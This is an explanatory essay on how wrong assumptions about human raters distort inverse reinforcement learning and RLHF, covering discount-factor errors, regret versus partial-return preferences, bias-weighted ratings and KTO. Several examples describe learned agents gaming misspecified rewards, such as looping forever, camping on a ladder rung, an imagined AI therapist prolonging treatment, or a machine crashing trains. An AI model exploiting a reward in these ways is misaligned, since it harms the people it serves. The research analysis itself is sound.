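The Boltzmann model can be wrong about a person in many ways and still lead to a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. This holds for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. The walker who gives in at the door of the doughnut shop does not meet this condition, because his most likely action there is a mistake.

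If the inferred reward function has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates an error in β but no other error. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors by either standard. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the effects of actions.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward function about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function would be. The same holds for an error about what actions lead to. In earlier work, they had written that a nearly correct discount factor would "presumably" lead to nearly correct rewards, and had left the question for later.

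For example, suppose a person's discount factor is 0.90, but the machine's model of her uses 0.91. One candidate reward function gives her 910 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. At 0.91, the later loss is worth 910 now, so the two cancel out and the model predicts that she will ignore the room. She does ignore it, so the reward function seems to fit her behaviour. But at 0.90 the loss is worth only 900, and each visit gains her 10 points. If tea is worth 1 point to her, a machine that adopts this reward function and plans with the right discount factor will send her into the room instead of making tea.

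Designers can't avoid this just by measuring discount factors carefully, because published estimates for people vary widely.

#### Two ways to measure a reward error

Skalse and Abate also criticise the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. Doubling every reward increases the distance but doesn't change what anyone should do. And if tea is worth 0.01 points more than coffee in one reward function and 0.01 less in another, the two are very close but rank the drinks in opposite orders. Their own measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and around 0.5 when they are unrelated.

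By this measure, no human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards can guarantee a small reward error when the observed behaviour is slightly off. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the tea drinker picks tea 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 points more to her than coffee, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less, so a change of half a percentage point in her behaviour reverses which drink we infer she prefers.

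If she really cares this little, serving her the wrong drink hardly matters, and the new measure exaggerates the harm. But she could make the same choices if she had a strong preference and chose carelessly, and then the wrong drink would matter a great deal to her.

#### Why the results differ

Both sets of theorems are correct, and they differ mainly in which reward functions they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes candidates like the one with the room. Their experiments also excluded such candidates, because the machine had to infer only the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad.

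Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, since it allows every reward function and a single bad case breaks a guarantee. They add that a designer may avoid some of the problems by ruling out strange reward functions in advance, though the true one must be among those that remain. In the grid experiment, for example, if the designer had ruled out a special horror of lava, a person who had one would avoid the dangerous route and the machine would infer that she didn't much value the goal. Skalse and Abate advise designers to inspect learned reward functions carefully and to combine behaviour with other kinds of data.

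### Options the person never considered

A machine can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that holds more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

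This error is fairly large on Hong and colleagues' measure. If the cheaper pack is worth 1 point more to her and β is 1, the robot's model gives her a 27% chance of buying the expensive one. But she buys it every time, so the divergence is 1.3.

Freedman and her colleagues tested such mistakes on four simulated grids of 400 squares, with lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person showed the robot the best route from her own list, while the robot assumed she had chosen from a different list. Regret here is the value the robot lost compared with what it would have achieved if it had known her real list:

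| Robot's mistake about her list | Was the best route on her list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some routes out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some routes | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some routes | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

If the best route is on both lists, she picks it whichever list she has, and the robot's mistakes do little harm on average. They can help by chance, which is why some of the averages are negative.

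The danger is in the last row, where the best route isn't on her list and the robot's list also leaves out some of the routes on hers. Her choice can then be the worst route on the robot's list. In one case, her list had only two routes, both bad, and she chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that she liked lava and long journeys. Such failures were uncommon. The median regret was zero in every row, but the worst case in the last row was 24.7.

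Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a person had more options, because then the person's choice is less likely to look like the worst one available. This wouldn't help the shopper, whose robot goes wrong by assuming she had more options than she did. The robot would have to find out what she had noticed, for instance by asking whether she saw the other pack.

Freedman and her colleagues point out that the random lists in these tests weren't realistic. They also ran one test with a plausible bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end of a task. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. Its regret was 0.67, a third of the value of the goal.

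### A small error in the hands of a strong optimiser

A more recent negative result resembles the one about the lamp. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine developers who test whether a machine's values match human values before they release it. In one example, the machine controls a railway junction with two trains approaching. People give the four possible outcomes values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The machine gives the first three the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. It passes any test that allows a mismatch on one outcome in four, and after release it crashes the trains because it values that outcome most.

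Cross and colleagues prove that when outcomes vary continuously, no such test is strict enough if it allows any disagreement. The machine's values could match human values almost everywhere but rise sharply in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome. They stress that they have shown only that such values can exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

The theorem doesn't change the conclusion about human models, because it assumes an error in the machine's values and doesn't explain how a wrong human model might cause one. But it does make a small reward error less reassuring. A thin spike in a person's behaviour seldom matters because she seldom acts on it, whereas a machine that searches for the highest value will go straight to a thin spike in its own values.

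How worrying this is depends on the form of the reward function. If the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, a small error puts the pad slightly to one side and creates no spikes in the reward. But a neural network that scores outcomes has a huge number of parameters, and Hong and colleagues concede that rewards may not change smoothly with their parameters. For such networks, their bound could hold while the machine badly overvalues a few outcomes. Cross and colleagues therefore favour machines that pick from the better options instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one.

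## What people judge when they compare two routes

When a machine learns from a person's comparisons, there is no doubt about which options she had, because she was shown both. But the method still requires an assumption about how she judged them. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters judge each clip by the total reward within it, and nearly all later RLHF research did the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption against the alternative that raters judge a clip by how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best available.

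### Two steps forward or two steps back

Suppose a delivery van starts three steps from its goal. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 points for reaching the goal. In clip A the van takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Most people would probably prefer A. But the van doesn't reach the goal in either clip, so the total reward is −2 in both, and the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often.

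Researchers call this total the clip's partial return, because it leaves out whatever happens after the clip ends. The rival model uses regret. In a game without chance, the regret of a clip is:

regret = value of the start − (partial return + value of the end)

The value of a position is the most reward the van can still collect from there. At the start it is 10 − 3 = 7. Clip A ends one step from the goal, where the value is 9, so its regret is 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0. Clip B ends five steps away, where the value is 5, so its regret is 7 − (−2 + 5) = 4. The regret model puts this 4-point gap into the Boltzmann formula, with lower regret in place of higher reward. At β = 1, it predicts people pick A 98% of the time.

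The two models also disagree when one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost nothing so far, so its partial return is higher. The regret model favours the car that escapes.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the decisions alone. For each action, they subtract its expected value from that of the best action. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but her regret is still above zero because buying the ticket was a poor bet. The model therefore assumes that raters care more about good decisions than lucky outcomes. It also assumes that they recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

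### What each kind of answer can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the people's own. They also prove that comparisons by partial return can leave the best policy undetermined.

For example, adding 2 points to the reward for every step means the van earns 1 point per step instead of losing 1. Clips A and B have the same number of steps, so their totals rise equally and the usual model still predicts an even split. But a van that earns a point for every step should drive around forever and never arrive. If people judge clips by partial return, the machine can't learn from comparisons of equal-length clips which of these two reward functions is right. Under the regret model, people's answers would change, because heading for the goal would no longer be best.

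Gambles cause a similar problem. Suppose a bet has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. A person who compares outcomes without error will always rank winning above not betting, and not betting above losing. Her rankings are the same whether the prize is 9 points or 11, although the bet is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

### The delivery game

These proofs don't show which model describes people, so Knox and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The players learned to drive a van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and some squares had a coin that added 1 point or a roadblock that subtracted 1. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars.

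Each player then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed players who had misunderstood the game or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

The regret model fitted the answers better. It gave the players' actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for a coin toss (figures converted from the paper's error scores). The difference is small, and neither model predicted individual answers well. Stronger evidence comes from pairs with the same gap in partial return. Players still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, which the partial-return model can't explain.

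The researchers then trained simulated drivers on the answers. Both models always led to near-perfect driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with between 18 and 90. It also did better in 100 simulated games where a program answered exactly as each model assumed people would.

For the test with human answers, the researchers collected some comparisons only to help the partial-return model. They paired clips that ended early with clips that didn't, which helps show whether a step earns or loses points. Without these pairs, the model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

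### Mistaking good moves for reward

A machine that assumes people judge by partial return can, surprisingly, learn to drive well even if they judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why. The machine learns each action's advantage from people who judge by regret, then treats it as a reward. An action's advantage is the value of taking that action minus the value of taking the best one.

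In the van example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because it adds two steps to the trip, the step itself and another to undo it. If the machine learns these numbers exactly, the mistake is harmless, because the highest total it can get is 0, and it gets that only by making the best move every time. The mistake can even speed up training, because the reward shows whether a move was good immediately rather than only once the machine reaches the goal.

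But comparing clips of equal length reveals only the differences between these numbers. The machine might learn 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away, which would fit the same answers. It would then gain 1 point each time it stepped back and forth, so it would do this forever and never reach the goal. If the learned numbers are too low instead, every loop loses points and the machine tries to end the task as soon as it can, which is fine for a delivery but not for a robot that is supposed to keep patrolling.

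A machine can avoid the problem by always taking the action with the highest learned number and never adding the numbers up, since adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change which is highest. Knox and colleagues compared this approach with the mistaken one in 1,080 simulated runs. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total reward of the best loop predicted which would do better. The researchers also added clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step. This brought the learned number for the best action closer to 0, but not all the way.

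Chatbot training may have avoided the problem by accident, because the standard method treats each reply as a separate task and looks for the highest-scoring reply, which is the right way to use an advantage. This explanation depends on raters judging replies by regret, which Knox offers only as a hypothesis in the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*. If developers added up the scores over a whole conversation, the chatbot might learn to prolong conversations or cut them short. Knox and colleagues warn that their results don't justify trusting the partial-return model, because it often gives a machine an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

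### Mistaking means for ends

A similar mistake can do much more damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, but in the second the vegetables are only a means to health.

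Being one step from the goal is a means for the van, with a value of 9 only because of what the van can do next. Suppose raters compare single moves by the value of the positions the moves lead to, and the machine assigns rewards to positions instead of moves. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough such comparisons, the standard method learns each position's value, plus some constant, and treats it as the reward. If the van collects 9 points for every moment it spends beside the goal, it has an incentive to stay there.

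When value is the reward, the van is rewarded repeatedly for being in a good position. Advantage gives the van no incentive to leave and come back, because it subtracts the value of the position the van is leaving.

This happened in a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues describe, in which a machine learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward function. To finish the level, it had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

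The machine can go badly wrong even if it mixes in only a little of the value:

learned reward = (1 − w) × true reward + w × value

Suppose a machine waits at a depot for 100 steps on average, passes through a middle state where it loses 1 point, reaches a goal worth 100 points and returns to the depot. Each round yields 99 points in about 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Because the wait is over once the machine reaches the middle state, being there is worth about 97 points more than being at the depot. With w at only 3% and the depot's value set to zero, the learned reward for the middle state rises from −1 to about 2. The machine can then collect about 2 points per step by staying there, compared with 1 per step for completing rounds. It therefore stays and actually loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

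Marklund and colleagues argue that a task is vulnerable when the machine can't return often to the states people really want and can easily stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards them. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is an early step in treatment. If the therapist earns reward for this, it could keep repeating one-minute exercises, since a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward.

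The paper proves the result about slight mixing only for its three-state example, and it acknowledges that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorem shows how sensitive some tasks are to this mistake, but not how many real tasks are that sensitive.

### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Developers can improve the human model, or they can try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with the delivery game. They steered some people towards partial return and others towards regret, in three ways:

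- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. Real developers couldn't do this, because they would need to know the reward function already.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on other maps, with feedback on whether their answers were correct.
- **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

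In a further test, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then compared clips from a game about a spaceship, which had different rewards. The table gives the share of answers that matched each model's choice. In each pair of figures, the first is for a control group and the second is for people steered towards that model:

| Method | People per group | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
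|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, more answers matched regret than partial return. This supports the 2022 finding, but it also left less room to move people towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that tiredness also helped stop training in regret from carrying over to the spaceship game. People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return.

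The effect of training is hard to separate from the effect of the question, because the trained groups also saw a new question. People trained in partial return, for instance, were asked which path had the "highest score so far". The groups were also small and included only people who understood the game well. In the experiment on wording, the researchers discarded data from 33 of the 60 people.

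The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider both the reward in the clip and where the van ended up, including any luck. The only significant change was towards regret, which leaves luck out.

Answers that fit a preference model better didn't always produce a better reward function. Training people to judge by regret helped the machine learn to drive well. Training them to judge by partial return made their answers fit the partial return model much better, but the machine that learned from those answers drove worse than one that learned from the control group. This was again partly because too few clips ended early. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons to supply the missing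 information.

### Is it legitimate to change people's answers?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how people express their wishes, not the wishes themselves. This is a reasonable defence of asking a clearer question. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves unclear whether a rater should judge the result so far or the driver's decisions, so two people with the same wishes may interpret it differently and give different answers. If the question specifies which of these to judge, the machine has less to infer about what each answer means.

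But the experiment can't show that training leaves people's wishes unchanged, because the researchers had told the players what each outcome was worth. Someone who rates advice about her health or her children has wishes of her own, which may not be settled. Feedback that marks some of her preferences as mistakes could change those wishes as well as her answers.

The trained players didn't fully accept what they had learned, either. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), those trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule they had learned at 4.2 on average, and those trained in regret at 6.3. The first group often gave answers they wouldn't have given by their own judgement. That does no harm if the developer records the answers as calculations of the score so far, but recording them as preferences will teach the machine to ignore where a route leads,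 even though the raters care about that.

Training also removes evidence that a model is wrong. If untrained people's answers don't fit the model, the developer learns that it describes them badly. Once people have learned to answer as the model assumes, a good fit shows only that the training worked. The developer's choice of model then becomes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and the raters' answers can no longer be evidence against it. Neither model covers the cognitive biases of people who rate text, so raters could follow the rule they had learned and still be biased.

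A developer could state the rule and let raters reject it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting answers of both kinds. People would say that winning the lottery is better than losing it if they judged by partial return, and that buying a ticket is a mistake if they judged by regret. A machine could learn from both answers if each were labelled with the question it was given for.

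## Biased raters and the training of language models

The partial-return and regret models differ in what raters are assumed to judge, but both treat raters' mistakes as random. Some mistakes are systematic, with most people erring in the same direction. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned against nuclear power as a student. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

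If developers ask raters to compare these two answers, most will prefer the wrong one, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. To correct this, Horter and colleagues proposed in May 2026 giving each comparison its own β and lowering it when the chosen answer seems to show a cognitive bias.

### Setting β for each comparison

With the usual fixed β, a choice that a rater has thought through counts as much as one she got wrong because of a well-known bias. Horter and colleagues change this as follows:

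1. A second language model, called the judge, reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. It estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. A formula turns D into a β between 0 and 1 for that comparison.
3. The reward model learns from all the comparisons, each with its own β. The lower the β, the less a comparison affects the rewards, and at β = 0 it has no effect.
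4. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot on this reward model as usual.

The formula in the second step is:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. Horter and colleagues chose both by testing values on held-out questions with known answers. For their larger dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, so a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The formula works almost like a switch.

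D depends on both the question and the rater's answer. A rater with statistical training who answers the Linda question correctly keeps a high β, even though the question misleads most people.

### Why a single β cannot help

Suppose three raters choose the biased answer about Linda for every one who chooses the correct answer. Let g be the reward of the correct answer minus the reward of the biased one. With a single β, the reward model fits these choices best when it gives the correct answer a probability of one in four:

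1 / (1 + exp(−βg)) = 1/4, so g = −ln(3)/β = −1.10/β

The gap is negative whatever β is, so the reward model scores the biased answer higher. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 widens the gap from −1.10 to −11, because a less reliable rater would need a bigger difference in reward to choose so consistently. Adding more raters with the same bias doesn't help.

Now let β be b₁ for correct choices and b₃ for biased ones. The reward model looks for the g that minimises its total error on the four choices:

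error = log(1 + exp(−b₁g)) + 3 × log(1 + exp(b₃g))

If g rises slightly from zero, the first term falls at a rate of b₁/2 and the second rises at a rate of 3b₃/2. The best g is therefore positive only if b₁ is more than three times b₃. With b₁ = 0.9 and b₃ = 0.1, the best g is about +1.7, and the reward model prefers the correct answer.

These two values of β are now weights on the evidence and don't describe how any rater chooses. At g = 1.7, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of 82% if the rater chooses it and the biased answer a probability of 46% if she chooses that one, which adds up to 128% rather than 100%. The correction to the reward comes from the judge's opinion about which answer is biased.

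Horter and colleagues' own tests support this. When they set β from the question alone, both answers to a question got the same β, and the trained model answered 9.4% of questions correctly. A fixed β gave 9.9%, and a β based on the chosen answer gave 54.6%.

Setting β for each rater has a similar weakness. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimated how reliability varied among 1,500 real raters, and found that people somewhat familiar with language models were more reliable than the baseline group. But the method estimates reliability and rewards together from the same choices. If most raters get the Linda question wrong, the few who answer it correctly will tend to look unreliable.

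### Tests with simulated raters

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal cognitive biases. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases, with 2,900 set aside for testing. The smaller, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, with only 21 set aside for testing. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and one biased answer.

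A program rated the answers in place of people. It simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, on these ratings.

On the larger dataset, the model trained with a separate β for each comparison chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model and about 1.8% for models trained with a fixed β. Results were similarly poor whether β was fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or chosen at random for each question.

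The researchers also changed the proportion of biased choices. The table compares their results with the gaps that the formulas above predict:

| Biased choices per correct one | Predicted gap, β = 1 | Correct answers, β = 1 | Predicted gap, β = 0.9 and 0.1 | Correct answers, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 47.9% | +3.0 | 82.7% |
| 3 | −1.10 | 1.8% | +1.7 | 67.6% |
| 5 | −1.61 | 1.8% | +1.0 | 53.5% |

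The method also worked on a second language model, Qwen3-8B, raising its share of correct answers from 45.8% to 60.0%. It didn't significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether models give truthful answers.

The smaller dataset provides weaker evidence. The trained model got 49.2% right, far above the 9–10% for a fixed β but only 8.3 points above the untrained model, a difference that was not statistically significant with 21 test questions. The same model did improve on 100 questions from the larger dataset about anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. It answered 44.3% correctly, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model.

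These tests were much simpler than ordinary chatbot training. Every question had a correct answer, and the ratings did not reflect differences in taste. On the larger dataset, the model only had to answer A or B. The results show that the method can counter a strong shared bias when a judge can recognise it, but they do not show how often real ratings have such a bias or how well a judge would find it in long answers.

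### A judge with the same biases

Language models pick up human biases from the text and ratings they learn from, as Horter and colleagues acknowledge. The judge might therefore approve of the same wrong answers as the raters.

On the smaller dataset, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. On the larger one, it was a version of Mistral-7B, which tended to pick the wrong answer for some biases. The researchers corrected this with 20 labelled examples per bias, reversing the judge's scores where it consistently picked the wrong answer. After this calibration, the judge was right 82.2% of the time.

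Horter and colleagues offer two reasons not to worry about a weak judge. They expect language models to be better at recognising a bias than at avoiding it, and they cite research in which a strong model trained on a weak model's labels outperformed the weak one. They also report that a poor judge did no harm in their experiments.

But the results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For all 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the trained model beat the fixed-β model by more than 80 percentage points. For the four on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 percentage point.

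A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose the reward model learns a single gap for all questions about the same bias. The judge is right on a share q of them, and each choice gets a β of 0.9 if the judge thinks it sound and 0.1 if not. The average β is then:

- 0.1 + 0.8q for correct choices
- 0.9 − 0.8q for biased choices

With three biased choices for each correct one, the first average has to be more than three times the second, which requires q to be above 81%. With five biased choices, q has to be above 92%. A judge can therefore be better than guessing and still fail to outweigh a large biased majority. This fits the experiment, in which the judge's accuracy was below 80% for every bias that showed almost no gain.

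The claim that a poor judge did no harm is also weaker than it sounds, because the judge was compared with a fixed β, which already produced almost no correct answers. If a judge shares the raters' bias and gives 0.1 to correct choices and 0.9 to biased ones, the predicted gap falls from −1.10 to −4.2. The model's answers can hardly get worse, but the reward model's error grows. For the four biases the judge couldn't detect, developers would probably have done better not to train the model.

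Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores until the judge was right only 57% of the time. By their measure, the changes to β still helped slightly more than they hurt. But they only recalculated β and did not train new models on the noisy scores. Random noise also differs from a bias that the judge shares with the raters.

The labelled examples are a better defence, because they bring in information from outside the judge. But they reverse the scores for one type of bias at a time, so developers need to know which bias each question might trigger, and ordinary ratings don't include that.

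### Overruling the rater

A rater could object that she meant what she said, and that a language model has no authority to discount her answer. Horter and colleagues accept that their method risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's answers only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Mental shortcuts save people effort, but a machine doesn't need them. People may also accept a chatbot's biased answer without much question, so passing the bias on could mislead them.

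This is a good reply in Linda's case, because most raters would probably change their answer if somebody explained why it can't be right. But the method assumes that people have such a truer preference behind the biased one, and other researchers dispute that assumption.

The reply is weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, one of the eight biases in the smaller dataset, in which people continue with something because of what they have already put into it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to finish a boat he and his daughter have been building for three years, and a rater prefers the answer that tells him to finish it. The rater may be giving too much weight to the three years, or she may think people should finish what they start with their children, and we can't tell which from her choice. If the judge gives that choice a high D, it may be treating a value as a mistake.

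Deciding which choices are mistakes requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. Psychological research supports that assumption much better in the Linda case than in the boat case. The experiments can't show how often a judge would confuse the two kinds of case, because the datasets already included the right answers.

The rater also never finds out that her answer counted for less. Developers could send doubtful comparisons back to raters with an explanation of the suspected bias and let them keep or change their answers, just as Horter's household robot checks with its user. This would cost more, but the rater would make the final decision.

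### RLHF as a survey

Developers can also try to prevent biased ratings by asking better questions. Suppose one chatbot answer says an operation has a 90% survival rate and another says it has a 10% mortality rate. The facts are the same, but the wording can change which answer raters prefer. A judge might lower the β for this comparison. A survey designer could instead reword the two answers to match before anyone rates them, or show different raters different versions to measure the effect.

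Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, urge AI researchers to use survey methodology to collect better training data and feedback. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, go further and describe RLHF itself as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. Developers choose people, ask them questions and combine their answers, as in a survey, and the result determines what a chatbot may say, as in content moderation. Booth also helped develop the method with a separate β for each comparison.

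D'Alonzo and colleagues criticise how developers select and instruct raters, drawing on OpenAI's public reports and product documentation since 2017. Developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour means, then remove disagreements or merge them into one score. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that, by the standards of survey research, developers do too little to establish whom the raters represent or whether the questions measure what they are meant to. They also conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values a chatbot reflects. A judge that sets β would add another set of instructions for outsiders to examine.

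In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had been making random errors in both directions, removing them should have changed the averages much less.

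This supports Horter and colleagues' view that errors in ratings don't average out. It doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, since the inconsistent raters may also have had different values from the other raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend different remedies for different problems. If a rater has no opinion about a bland greeting but has to score it, developers should exclude her answer or give it less weight. If her opinion depends on how the question is worded, they should improve the question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they should define the term. Only stable, genuine disagreements call for methods that represent different people's values.

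Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding these problems by repeating questions on another day, with different wording or in a different order. A bias judge would still be useful, because a rater who makes the same mistake about Linda every time will pass a test that only repeats the question. But a bias judge isn't designed to detect that two raters understand "helpful" differently.

### KTO and prospect theory

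Kahneman and Tversky also developed prospect theory, which describes how people value risky outcomes. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and losses affect them more than gains of the same size. This second tendency is called loss aversion. For a gain or loss of x dollars, the theory's standard formula is:

- value of a gain = x^0.88
- value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

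The numbers are medians from experiments with monetary gambles. By this formula, a person who judges the odds correctly would need a possible win of about $251 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used this theory to design a training method for language models. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, doesn't need comparisons. It learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, which are easier to collect. The method gives each answer a value:

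- value of a good answer = λ₁ / (1 + exp(−s(r − z)))
- value of a bad answer = λ₂ / (1 + exp(−s(z − r)))

Here r measures how much more likely the model has become to give this answer since training began. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model now gives. Training raises the total value, so it makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to this average. The number s sets how quickly the value levels off. It is β in the paper, but it is not the rationality parameter.

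Setting λ₂ higher than λ₁ makes KTO loss-averse, because avoiding bad answers then counts for more than producing good ones. But both are 1 by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it was usually best to give good answers equal or slightly greater weight, after adjusting for how many of each the data contained. KTO's success therefore doesn't depend on loss aversion, though they suggest that it may be more useful for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

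In its developers' 2024 tests, KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test it raised the score on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. This is evidence that the formula works well for training, but a mathematics score can't show that the formula describes how raters think.

KTO also wouldn't correct a bias that most raters share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two answers, KTO with its default weights moves the model towards the one the majority prefers. This is useful when the minority's labels are mistakes, but if there are three biased choices about Linda for each correct one, KTO moves the model towards the biased answer.

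Horter and colleagues use psychology to identify choices that should count for less, while KTO uses it to describe what people value. If a rater prefers cautious advice about her savings because she hates losing money, a bias judge might reduce the influence of her choice, whereas a loss-averse version of KTO would weigh a bad answer more heavily than a good one. Neither method can determine from her rating whether she would want to be less afraid of losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that a formula based on monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't match how people judge text.

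## Stating preferences or showing them in an experiment with lotteries

When a choice might reflect either a bias or a value, we can ask the person what she wants, but she may also describe her wishes badly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence by having AI agents predict people's choices between lotteries. One agent learned from choices the person had already made, and the other from instructions she had written. The researchers had in mind cases like that of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

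### How the experiment worked

The participants were adults in the United States, whom Ellis and Huang recruited online. The main part had four steps:

1. They chose between two lotteries 13 times. The screen also showed figures such as each lottery's average payment.
2. They wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look at their 13 choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on it.
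3. They decided whether an agent acting for them should get their choices or their instructions.
4. They chose between 13 new pairs of lotteries themselves.

Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the earlier choices and another copy the instructions, and each predicted the new choices. A participant's bonus could come from a lottery that an agent had picked for her, so she had a reason to write useful instructions. She didn't know that the researchers would check the agents against her new choices. Knowing this might have tempted her to make them match.

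Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang removed six whose instructions were useless, such as "select A", and 23 who had pasted in text that they might not have written themselves. These are the results for the remaining 267:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
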